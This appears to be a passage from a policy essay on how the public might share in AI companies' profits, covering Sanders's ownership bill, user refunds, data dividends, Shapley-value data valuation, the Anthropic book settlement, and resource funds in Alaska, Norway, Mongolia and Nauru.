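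Poll results on public ownership depend heavily on what the question mentions. The Sanders bill includes both a yearly payment from AI companies and a provision letting political appointees choose half of a company's directors. A poll that asked only about the payment would measure how much people want the money, and one that asked only about the appointees would measure how far they trust the government, so neither would show whether people support the bill.

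### Public claims, nationalisation and bailouts

Sanders's main argument for public ownership is that the public has already contributed to AI. AI companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. His bill calls AI a "public resource" and cites Alaska's oil fund, and his Senate office also cites Norway's. The Cato Institute replies that those governments already owned the oil, whereas this bill would take shares from private companies.

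Writing something that an AI company used does not give people a legal right to half of the company, but AI companies' profits do depend on work they did not pay for. That argument supports paying more people than Sanders's fund would, because novelists in Nigeria and programmers in India also wrote some of the training data and would get nothing from the fund.

A public stake might also make the government's involvement in AI more legitimate and give the public a say in companies' decisions. Sanders told reporters that he wants people to have "the ability to stand up and say no". But a government does not need to own shares to say no. Amodei proposes a law that would let it block a model that independent testers found too dangerous. He would limit that power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three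 worse. A regulator with this power would not need to compensate shareholders or worry about dividends.

Board seats would give the public more information and wider influence than regulation alone. A regulator mostly sees what a company submits, often when the product is nearly ready, while a director can read the safety testing budget a year earlier and object if it is too small. Directors can also influence decisions that no safety law covers, such as whether to replace workers or how much to charge. These advantages for users come from the shares' voting rights rather than from the profits shared with the public.

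David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, called the plan nationalisation and warned that it would speed up the merging of corporate and government power. The danger is greatest for systems that a government could use against its own citizens. A government that chose half the directors of every major AI company could obtain a surveillance system more easily than one that had to persuade independent companies to build it. Staggered terms, cross-party appointments and published votes would reduce this danger, but the bill has the president choose from lists drawn up by two congressional leaders, who may belong to the president's party. A 5% stake without votes raises this concern much less. Lichtenberg reports a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies.

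Another worry is that taxpayers will end up paying for the companies' losses. Lichtenberg describes a stake in businesses that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer". That is fair if the government buys its shares, because the company receives cash, but not if the company gives the shares away or pays them as a tax. Sanders's office claims that if AI companies fall in value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose no money, but citizens who had come to rely on a yearly payment would receive less.

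Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government a reason to make sure these companies never fail. If investors expected the government to rescue AI companies, they would lend to them at lower interest rates and worry less about the risks the companies took, much as depositors and shareholders did at the American thrifts.

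Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to save a failing AI company. The ban does not cover the rest of the federal budget, and a later Congress could repeal it. In a crash, Congress would be under heavy pressure to do so, because 340 million people would be expecting a payment from the same few companies.

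## Payments to users and to the people whose data trained the models

Citizens would receive a public dividend because of where they live, whereas two narrower claims on AI profits depend on what a person has done. Users can claim a share because their payments produce the profit. People whose writing, pictures or code trained the models can claim one because the product could not exist without their work. Many people could make both claims, but payments to users would exclude a novelist who doesn't use chatbots, and a subscriber who has published nothing would have little claim to payments for training data.

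### Refunds in proportion to use

A consumer cooperative is a business owned by its customers. It charges ordinary prices during the year, then returns the surplus to its members in proportion to what each bought. Cooperatives call this refund a patronage dividend. The Rochdale Pioneers, who opened a shop in the north of England in 1844, popularized the practice.

A company with shareholders could promise the same refund and then cancel its effect by raising the price. Suppose each unit of an AI service costs 10 to provide, and the company earns most by charging 20. It promises to return half its margin, the gap between price and cost, and then raises the price to 30. The margin is now 20 and the refund is 10. Users who take the refund into account know they are still paying 20, so they buy as much as before, and the company still keeps 10 on each unit.

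Promising users a larger share of the margin does not help, because the company can raise its list price to offset the refund. If the unit cost is c and the company's most profitable price without refunds is p, a company that returns a share s of the margin can list the service at c + (p − c) ÷ (1 − s). For example, if the unit cost is 10, the original price is 20 and the company promises users 90% of the margin, the list price becomes 110 and the refund 90, so users still pay 20 after the refund.

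| Arrangement | List price | Refund | User pays in the end | Seller keeps per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Half the margin returned, price free to rise | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Half the margin returned, price held at 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Cooperative returning the whole margin | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The refund saves users money if something limits the list price, such as a regulator or a contract that fixes the fee for several years. Most of the protection then comes from that limit, and the company may respond by serving a model that is cheaper to run for the same fee.

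Raising the list price to 30 also fails if users ignore the refund when they decide what to buy, because the higher price would drive them away. The company's best list price is then still 20, and users get back 5 they had not counted on. But a refund that nobody notices attracts no customers, so a company would offer it only out of conscience or because a law required it. Users who count on the refund and then forget to claim it do worst, since they pay the full 30.

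Equal payments can also work. If everyone receives the same amount regardless of how much they use the service, buying more brings no extra refund, so a higher price still reduces the company's sales as usual. This works for a service that charges by the word, but not for a flat monthly subscription, where every customer buys exactly one unit and an equal payment is a refund on the fee. To avoid that, the money would have to go to people whether or not they subscribed, like a dividend to all citizens.

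A cooperative has no motive to inflate its prices this way, because its members own the business and get the whole margin back. A list price of 30 would only mean a refund of 20, and no outside shareholder would gain from the overcharge. Members of a large cooperative may still have as little say in practice as depositors had in the American mutual thrifts.

A cooperative would struggle to pay for the development of advanced AI. Many cooperatives raise capital by holding back part of each member's refund. One with 50 million members that held back $5 a month from each would collect $3 billion a year, a small part of what a leading AI developer spends. Members could also want things that harm other people, so even a well-run cooperative would protect its users better than the public.

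Refunds in proportion to use have another drawback for AI, because use is a poor measure of benefit. If the refund depends on the number of messages, someone who has to ask a tax question ten times to get a correct answer receives ten times as much as someone who gets it on the first attempt. People would also have a reason to keep chatting after they have what they came for, and the company would welcome that if it wanted to show investors how much time people spend with its product.

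### Shares for users

A company can also set aside shares for its users. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, announced a Host Endowment shortly before it went public in December 2020. Airbnb planned to put 9.2 million of its shares into the endowment and to start spending once they were worth more than $1 billion, which required a share price of about $109. The shares sold for $68 in the public offering and closed their first day of trading at about $145, which put the endowment above the threshold.

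Individual hosts received none of the shares but could apply for grants for things such as education, safety equipment or help after a natural disaster, according to BloombergQuint's *Airbnb Creates Endowment, Advisory Board for Hosts Ahead of IPO*. A board of 10 to 15 hosts would give its views every month, but Airbnb would decide where the money went, ITWeb reported. The endowment's shares had no voting rights, according to BizTech Asia. Divided equally among the roughly four million hosts at the time, the shares would have been worth about $330 per host after the first day of trading.

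Uber rewarded its drivers more directly. A critic of the endowment, writing on Airbnb's forum in *Airbnb plans stock market splash in 2020*, pointed out that Uber had spent over $300 million on awards to 1.1 million of its longest-serving drivers, or about $270 each. Drivers could take the award in cash or use it to buy shares at the offer price. Uber could not later change the purpose of that money, whereas Airbnb kept control of its endowment, much as Anthropic has kept control of its Public Benefit Fund.

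Hosts and drivers supply a service, so they are closer to employees than to the people who use an AI assistant. No leading AI developer appears to have given people shares for using its products. Such a gift would only slightly reduce the conflict between users and shareholders. If users together owned 5% of a company, they would recover at most five cents of every extra dollar it charged them, and if their shares carried no votes, they could not use them to oppose the price increase.

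### Where the revenue comes from

How a company earns money may matter more to users than who shares the profit, because each way of charging also rewards the company for something other than making a better product.

| Source of revenue | What else raises profit |
|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Subscribers who rarely use the service, or a cheaper model behind the same fee |
| Price per word | Longer answers |
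| Advertising | More time spent with the assistant, and answers that lead to advertisers' products |

Suppose a user asks an assistant which laptop to buy. Laptop A suits her best, but the maker of laptop B will pay the AI company $40 if she buys B. Recommending B also costs the company $15 on average, because some users notice and leave. The company therefore gains $25 by steering her to B. If it gives half its profit to users, it still gains $12.50, so it recommends B. If it refuses commissions, recommending B would lose it $15, so it recommends A.

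If the company had to share only the commission, it would keep part of the $40 but still bear the whole cost of losing users' trust. In this example, it would switch to recommending laptop A once it had to give away more than $25 of the commission. A heavy levy on advertising revenue could therefore change an assistant's answers in cases where sharing total profit would not.

In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. In February Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads and said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered.

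Anthropic's pledge costs it revenue, and users can check whether the company keeps it, since they would see the advertisements. Hidden payments for favourable answers would be much harder to detect, but a company that took them while denying it would risk prosecution for deceiving consumers. The law gives no such protection if a company openly changes its policy. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in a 1998 research paper that advertising would bias search engines against their users' interests. Google began selling advertisements alongside its search results two years later.

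Advertising also lets people who cannot afford a subscription use a better assistant. A company that gives up advertising has to charge those people, limit their use or cover the cost from its other customers.

### Proposals to pay for data

The idea of paying people for their data reached a wide audience in February 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in his State of the State speech that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He had asked his aides for a proposal but did not indicate whether he wanted a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else, according to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*. The speech did not lead to any payments to consumers.

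A group of economists and technologists had already suggested a more ambitious change. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argued that technology companies treat data as something they simply find, when it is partly the product of users' work. The group's Brookings Institution commentary of the same name, written for a wider audience, described the big platforms as monopsonists, meaning buyers with so little competition that they can hold down the price they pay. Users might respond by forming data labor unions, which could bargain for payment, certify the quality of members' data and call strikes. The law could help by giving users ownership of their data and perhaps a minimum data wage.

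In *The AI Dividend*, the computer scientists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2023) preferred a flat fee. Companies with more than $10 million in yearly revenue would pay it on everything their AI systems generated in the United States, and the Commerce Department would divide the money equally among American adults every quarter. In an essay of the same title, Schneier (2023) gave a starting rate of $0.001 per word and predicted a dividend of a couple of hundred dollars a year.

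At a fee of $0.001 per word, a $200 dividend requires companies to generate 200,000 words a year for each adult, or about 550 a day. That volume is plausible, but the money would be harder to find. Paying roughly 265 million adults would take $53 billion a year, more than Anthropic's yearly revenue as of May 2026. A reader of Schneier's blog calculated that OpenAI was charging developers at the time $0.002 for about 750 words from one of its cheaper models. The fee on those words would have been $0.75, or 375 times the price. Raghavan and Schneier answer that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would leave most uses affordable, because human writing costs so much more. That may be true of a letter, but the fee would be $1,000 for an AI agent that wrote a million words while working through a problem.

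The dividend payments are equal because working out whose data contributed to which answer would be difficult and invasive, Schneier writes, and because paying people by the word would encourage them to produce "endless drivel", perhaps with AI. But someone who writes a medical textbook gets the same as someone who writes nothing, so the dividend gives nobody a reason to produce the material that AI companies need.

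Vincent (2026) proposes a tax that falls when a company can show where its data came from. The tax authority would presume that part of the profit from a highly capable system came from data that belongs to everyone. In his example, a system earns $10 billion in rents and the presumed share is 50%, so the company owes tax on $5 billion. If it shows that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent does not specify a tax rate, but at 20% this evidence would save the company $500 million a year, so it would gain by licensing the data if the licences cost less than that. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and Vincent acknowledges that the plan fails if companies capture them.

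Lawmakers have mostly worked on control over data rather than payment for it:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would let people sue companies for training AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.
- The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require companies to be more open about their training data, as PYMNTS reports.
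- House Republicans introduced two bills in April 2026 to set a single national standard for collecting, sharing and selling personal data, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026).
- A draft Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Personal Data Ownership Act* (2026) would recognise residents' property right in their personal data.

The *You Own the Data Act*, which Congressman Michael Cloud introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2026, declares that data is the property of the user who creates it. Users could have their data corrected or deleted, and could sue a large company for $100 to $750 per violation. The bill provides no dividend. It covers identifying information such as browsing history and private messages, so it would do little for a journalist whose published articles trained a model.

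One clause may defeat much of the bill's purpose, because owning data is worth little to people who must sign it away to get an account. The section on default settings lets a company require users to consent to the transfer of their data before they can use the service. The Office of Congressman Michael Cloud says the bill stops companies from demanding data as a condition of service, and the same purpose appears in the bill's official title, but courts generally follow the text of a law over its title.

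### Measuring one person's contribution

Paying people by contribution requires a way to measure what each person contributed. Researchers usually start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Each contributor receives the average of what they add when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have repair notes that could be used to train an AI system. Ana's and Ben's notes cover the same machines, so a system earns $60 whether it is trained on one set or both. Cleo's notes cover different machines and always add $40, so all three sets together earn $100.

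| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$30** | **$30** | **$40** |

The payments add up to $100, and Ana and Ben, who contribute equally, receive the same amount. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies these and a few similar fairness conditions.

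The difficulty is finding out what each combination of contributors would earn. Three contributors form seven combinations, 20 form about a million, and 300 form more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The standard method trains a separate model on each combination, and training even one large model is expensive.

Researchers have found several shortcuts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 random orders instead of trying every one, and uses a smaller stand-in model for the tests. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains one model per source and uses those models to estimate the combinations, though it must still evaluate every combination. Wang and colleagues avoid retraining. A model learns in many small steps, and at each step their method estimates how much each piece of data improved the model's performance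 on a chosen test. The sum of a piece's estimates is its value for that particular model.

They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They found that a text contributed significantly to the model's handling of a passage on the same topic even when the two shared no wording, so a rule that paid only for copied sentences would miss much of what writers provide. They also found that about 16% of a carefully selected collection made the model worse, so a rule that paid strictly by contribution would charge the people who supplied that data.

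Payments also become harder to calculate as the number of contributors grows. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, one owner's value shrinks in proportion to log(I) ÷ I as the number of owners, I, grows. At that rate, going from a thousand owners to a million cuts each owner's value to about one five-hundredth of what it was. An estimate's error would have to be smaller than the value itself for the estimate to be a usable basis for payment.

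Even a perfect calculation would measure only a contribution to a test score, so someone would still have to decide how much of the profit came from data and how much from chips, engineers and a well-known brand. Vincent says his 50% figure is a placeholder. He recommends spending the money on broad public purposes for now instead of paying individuals.

### Why personal data sells so cheaply

A fair share and a market price can be very different. Ana's Shapley value is $30, but the company loses nothing if she refuses to sell, as long as it has Ben's notes. The same is true of Ben, so each will undercut the other until the price is close to zero. Cleo can hold out for up to $40 because nobody else has what she has. If Ana and Ben bargain together, they can threaten to withhold notes worth $60, which is the best argument for a data union.

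*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when people share their data with a platform, they lower the price of other people's data. The platform uses each person's data to learn about others who resemble her. Those others then have less privacy left to protect, so they will sell their own data for less, and their sales lower her price in turn.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' 2021 slides on the model, the total price of two people's data is v × (2 − ρ²)² ÷ (4 − ρ²). Here v is how much each values her privacy, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are alike in everything the platform wants to know. If v is $100, one person selling alone wants $50, and two unrelated people want $100 between them. With a correlation of about 0.95, the two together cost only $39, which is less than the platform would have paid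 for one person's data alone.

At that correlation, the platform would still buy both people's data if they valued their privacy at three times what the information was worth to it. The low price therefore does not show that people care little about privacy. Because the price is low, a data dividend at market prices would pay very little, and it could make matters worse by persuading more people to sell information about their friends. The slides cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used 270,000 Facebook users to gather information on about 50 million others.

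In this model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A uniform tax on data sales sometimes helps. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer an intermediary that would process people's data before the platform sees it, removing anything it reveals about those who chose not to share.

### How much a royalty would pay

Each person's payment depends mostly on how many people share the money. If Anthropic paid a 10% royalty on yearly revenue of $47 billion, the level it was approaching in May 2026, $4.7 billion a year would be available.

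| Who shares the royalty | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| About 6 billion internet users | $0.78 each |
| 340 million Americans | $14 each |
| The owners of 482,000 books | $9,750 per book |

If a royalty were divided among everyone who has written online, nearly all of them would get less than it costs to send the money. Paying the same royalty only to the owners of half a million books would give them a meaningful income, but it would leave out everyone else whose work trained the models. Book owners are also easier to pay because publishers keep records of who wrote what.

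### Anthropic's settlement over pirated books

Three writers sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books from two online collections, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covers 482,000 books, and a federal judge gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. The owners of each book will receive about $3,000, which authors often have to share with their publishers, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Owners had claimed about 91% of the books by the time of the approval, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

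Anthropic's settlement of a copyright lawsuit is far larger than any payment for data under a voluntary scheme. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, or between $362 million and $72 billion for 482,000 works. Anthropic could have won at trial, but the upper figure was large enough to ruin it, so it had a strong reason to settle.

The settlement does not pay authors a royalty for training. In June 2025 the judge then handling the case ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The Associated Press describes the pirated books as material for training Claude, but Anthropic has told the court that none of its commercially released language models was trained on any part of the two pirated collections. Under the settlement, the company must destroy the pirated files,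 and the authors can still sue over its future conduct and over anything its models produce.

The case gives other developers a strong reason to buy books, because a $20 copy costs far less than a $3,000 settlement. But under that ruling they could buy just one copy of each, and the author would earn no more than from any other sale.

### Making data costly or refusable

A payment changes how a company treats the people who supply its data only if the amount depends on what the company does with their data, or if they can refuse. A fixed share of profit, whether paid to writers or to everyone, meets neither condition. Raghavan and Schneier's proposed fee does depend on the company's conduct, but mainly on how many words it generates. Their plan exempts only products trained exclusively on data whose creators gave explicit permission, so a company that licensed 99% of its data would still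 pay in full. In return for the fee, companies would receive a compulsory licence to train on public data, so people could no longer refuse.

Vincent's tax is better designed in this respect, because each additional licence can lower what a company owes. It would reward companies for finding out where their data came from and reaching agreements with the people who produced it. Enforcement is its weak point, because a company knows far more about its training data than any auditor does.

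The power to refuse is even stronger when the company needs new material. Fagan (2026) describes how publishers lose income and put up paywalls as AI summaries replace visits to their websites, while AI developers depend more on what they publish. A newspaper with original reporting is in Cleo's position and can ask for a good price. But Brookings reports that publishers cannot keep their work out of Google's AI products without also becoming harder to find in its search results. A right to refuse has little value if a publisher loses readers by using it, so competition law may do more for publishers here than a new dividend would.

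Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is too late for that person to refuse, because deleting the records does not remove what the model has learned from them. Seger and colleagues suggest licensed datasets as a way to pay creators before training, but leave open whether and how creators should be paid while the model continues to earn money. After training, a writer is in the same position as Kydland and Prescott's investors, who cannot take back what they have invested. A licence that expired and required the company to pay again or stop using the model would restore some of the writer's bargaining power.

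Making data expensive may protect the leading companies from competition, because large developers can afford $1.5 billion and new ones cannot. Castro (2026) warns in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* that strict rules will move AI development to more permissive countries, and recommends technical opt-outs instead. Opting out is a mild form of refusal that protects only people who know about it, and only if companies respect it. Companies can still use everyone else's data for free.

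Stronger data rights would also not affect most of a developer's other decisions. A company could pay fairly for every book and still release a chatbot before it finished testing, because the people who sell it data have no say over what it does with the finished product.

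## What resource funds and citizen shares show about keeping the promise

Governments have promised their citizens a share of oil, coal and phosphate money for decades, so we can see which promises lasted. Alaska and Norway, which Senator Sanders cites as precedents for his AI fund, put their oil money into public funds. Mongolia gave every citizen shares in a coal company. Nauru, a Pacific island that grew rich on phosphate, lost most of its fund. The four cases differ in where the money came from, what law protected it and who could change the payout, but all four governments faced pressure to spend more.

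### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska owns the land above its largest oil fields, so companies pay the state royalties on what they extract. In 1976, the year before the pipeline from those fields opened, voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of royalties and similar mineral income into a new Permanent Fund. The state may invest the money paid in, called the principal, but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. The Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the amendment was meant to save for the future and to prevent wasteful spending of the oil money about to "flood" the state. At the end of June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, including $59.4 billion of principal, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages it.

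Under the constitution, however, the fund's income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", so the legislature decides what to do with it. In 1980 legislators voted to pay some of it to residents, with more for those who had lived in Alaska longer. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the unequal payments violated newcomers' right to equal treatment. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000, and each year's dividend has been the same for every eligible resident. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, expected people who received a cheque every year to defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it.

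Ordinary law sets the formula. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21% would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, $2.1 billion, would give 600,000 eligible residents $3,500 each. Using five years of income keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the payment.

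### The veto of 2016

The price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Alaska had no income tax or statewide sales tax, so its budget depended heavily on oil. The legislature still approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut that to $695.65 million, and each Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what the legislature had intended. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but they met in July and did not hold one. Walker said the cut was necessary to preserve future dividends (The Washington Times, 2017).

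A serving senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature set aside the fund's income for dividends automatically, leaving the governor nothing to veto. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its drafters wanted elected officials to choose between competing needs each year. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but not income coming out of it. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes a critic of the ruling who complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required them to pay.

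The dividend had always been this insecure. The legislature had approved the money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid the same constitutional problem. For more than 30 years it approved the amount the formula called for, so few Alaskans had reason to notice that it could have approved less.

### Bargaining over the dividend since 2016

Walker's veto was a response to an emergency, but the dividend did not recover when the emergency ended. Alaska now withdraws 5% of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and public services. This withdrawal supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. Larger dividends therefore leave legislators with less to spend on schools or the police.

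The 2026 bargaining shows how far the dividend has moved from the formula. The totals come from the Alaska Legislature's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026).

| Stage | Total for dividends | Each person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's request | $2,366 million | About $3,650 to $3,800 |
| House of Representatives | $992 million | $1,500 |
| Final budget | $674 million | $1,000 |

Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted to follow the old dividend formula, which the Juneau Independent estimated would pay about $3,650. The Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* put it at roughly $3,800. Alaskans got $1,000, a little over a quarter of either estimate, plus $200 towards their energy bills. The $1,000 matched the 2025 dividend, which had been the lowest ever after inflation.

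The state was not short of money this time, because war in Iran had pushed the price of Alaskan oil above $100 a barrel. One Republican legislator said the state was "absolutely swimming in money". The majority preferred to spend most of the extra revenue on schools, infrastructure and other services, and the House passed the budget by 21 votes to 19. Legislators had learned in 2016 that they could pay less than the formula set, and even in a good year they had other uses for the money.

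The reduction takes the same amount from everyone, so poor families lose a much larger share of their income. The Juneau Independent estimates that a family of four lost $10,600 in 2026, which is about 27% of a $40,000 income but less than 3% of a $400,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that withholding the dividends in effect spares wealthier residents, people from other states and oil companies higher taxes. He campaigns for the dividend, but the arithmetic supports him on who loses most relative to income, unless poorer families gain more than their share of the services the money pays for.

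Some politicians want to settle the dividend's future permanently. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending it with a final payment of $10,000 a person (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). For 600,000 people, that would cost about $6 billion. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans a constitutional amendment on the fund and has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider compromise. Keithley explains that the amendment could either contain a dividend formula or require the legislature to follow one set by law. A formula in the constitution would be safer, because the legislature could change one set by law.

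Separating principal from income has also created a problem, because the state can spend only what is in the fund's earnings reserve. At the end of June the reserve held $10.6 billion of realised earnings beyond the $4 billion already committed for the next year. This would cover fewer than three more $4 billion withdrawals if the fund earned nothing. The state could run out of money to withdraw while still owning a fund worth tens of billions. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation wants to merge the two accounts to prevent this. Keithley objects that a merger on its own would let the state keep spending in bad years by drawing on principal it cannot touch today.

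### Norway's spending guideline

Norway taxes the profits from oil and gas production at 78%. The state also owns stakes in many of the fields and about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. It puts its income from all of these into one fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. The fund passed 22 trillion kroner in June 2026, and its returns now exceed Norway's income from oil exports (Gullström, *Oljefonden passerar 22 000 miljarder*, 2026). In October it was worth more than $2 trillion and was the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter*, 2026).

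By law, money can leave the fund only for the state budget and only after a vote in parliament. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should over time spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they put at 4% a year until 2017 and at 3% since then. The constitution protects neither the fund nor the guideline, so an ordinary majority in parliament could spend all of the money.

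No majority has come close to doing so. Spending rose above 3% during the pandemic in 2020, as the guideline allows in a crisis, and then came back down. The government has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is about 2.8% of 22 trillion.

The guideline has been easy to keep because the fund has grown so fast. When the fund passed 10 trillion kroner in 2019, 3% was 300 billion. At 22 trillion, 3% is 660 billion, so governments have been able to double what they spend from the fund without breaking the rule. EconoTimes' *Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026) reports that the fund's value dropped by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because the krone strengthened. That reduces what 3% allows by about 20 billion kroner, which is small compared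 with the whole budget. A long fall in the markets would be a harder test. If the fund lost a third of its value, 3% would allow about 220 billion less.

Norwegians also pay substantial income and sales taxes, so their government has other sources of money besides the fund. Alaska has no income tax, and its legislators would find it easier to reduce the dividend than to introduce one. But a growing part of Norway's budget comes from the fund, according to *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart* (Vigsnæs, 2026), an article by the public broadcaster that lets readers look up their notional share of the fund.

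Norway's fund pays nothing to individuals. The proposed spending for 2027 comes to about 109,000 kroner, or more than $11,000, for each of the country's roughly 5.6 million people, who receive it as public services or lower taxes. This is far more than Alaska has ever paid anyone in a single year, so a share of resource profits can be large and durable without being paid directly to individuals.

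### Mongolia's shares in a coal mine

In Mongolia's 2008 election, both main parties promised cash to every citizen from the country's expected mining boom. In 2011 the government began giving every citizen shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi. This state company mines part of Tavan Tolgoi, one of the world's largest deposits of coal for steelmaking. The government also paid everyone 21,000 tugrik a month, about $17, until mid-2012.

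The company had hardly begun to earn money. In 2011 it took a $350 million advance from Chalco, a Chinese state-owned company, against future deliveries of coal, and spent much of it on the monthly payments. Coal prices then fell, and the company spent years repaying the advance. Paying the public before there were profits to share left the mine with less to invest.

The shares were most useful to people just before elections. Before the vote in June 2012, the government let citizens exchange some of their shares for cash. Before the vote in June 2016, it bought back more of them for about 300,000 tugrik a person (roughly $150 at the time). The governing party lost both elections. A planned sale of shares on foreign stock exchanges would have given citizens a market price and let them sell when they chose, but it was repeatedly postponed.

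Regular dividends started only around 2021. Someone who had kept a full holding of 1,072 shares then received about 96,000 tugrik, or $34, for the year. The 2016 buy-back had paid as much as three years of such dividends for part of a holding, so selling was reasonable, especially after five years without any earnings from the shares.

Owning shares also gave citizens little power over the company, because the state kept the controlling stake and appointed the managers. In December 2022, thousands of people protested in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, over allegations that officials and businesspeople had stolen coal on its way to China. The protesters were shareholders in the company at the centre of the scandal, but they had to learn about it from the news and protest publicly to object.

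### Nauru's lost trust

Nauru has about 10,000 people. After independence in 1968 it took control of its phosphate, a mineral used in fertiliser, and put part of the income into a trust for when the mines were empty. By around 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion, or about A$100,000 per person.

Nauru's government and the trust's managers lost nearly all of the trust's money. They bought hotels and office buildings that performed badly, backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks, and borrowed against the trust's property to cover budget deficits as the phosphate ran out. In 2004 creditors took over its remaining buildings, including a skyscraper in Melbourne. Many Nauruans had a direct claim on the money as landowners, but the trust published little about its finances, so they could not see the losses in time to stop them.

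In 2015, Nauru set up a new trust fund with contributions from Australia and other donors. The fund's rules bar withdrawals until the 2030s, and donors sit on the committee that oversees it. Nauru has given up the power to spend its savings early, much as Schelling recommended in his theory of commitment. The donors can enforce the restriction because they also contribute to the fund.

### What keeps a payout going

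| Promise | What protects it | Who can change it | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's principal | Constitution | Legislators and voters together | The state never spent it |
| Alaska's dividend | Ordinary law | Legislators and the governor, every year | Cut by half in 2016 and to about a quarter of the formula by 2026 |
| Norway's 3% guideline | Agreement among parties | A majority in parliament | Exceeded in 2020, then kept |
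| Mongolia's coal shares | Government decisions | The government | Buy-backs before elections and years without dividends |
| Nauru's first trust | Trust law with little disclosure | The government and its managers | Lost |

Hammond was right that recipients would defend a payment they could see. In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and 83% said no, even though the question promised that dividends would come first. In 2018 Walker ended his re-election campaign shortly before the vote, and Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend.

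But people who receive a dividend also use public services. In 2019 Dunleavy tried to fund a larger dividend by cutting public spending, including the state university's funding, and opponents started a campaign to remove him from office. Voters wanted the dividend, the services and no income tax, and the state could not afford all of them. Legislators reduced the dividend because that needed only a yearly vote, while spending the principal needed the approval of two-thirds of each house and then a majority of voters.

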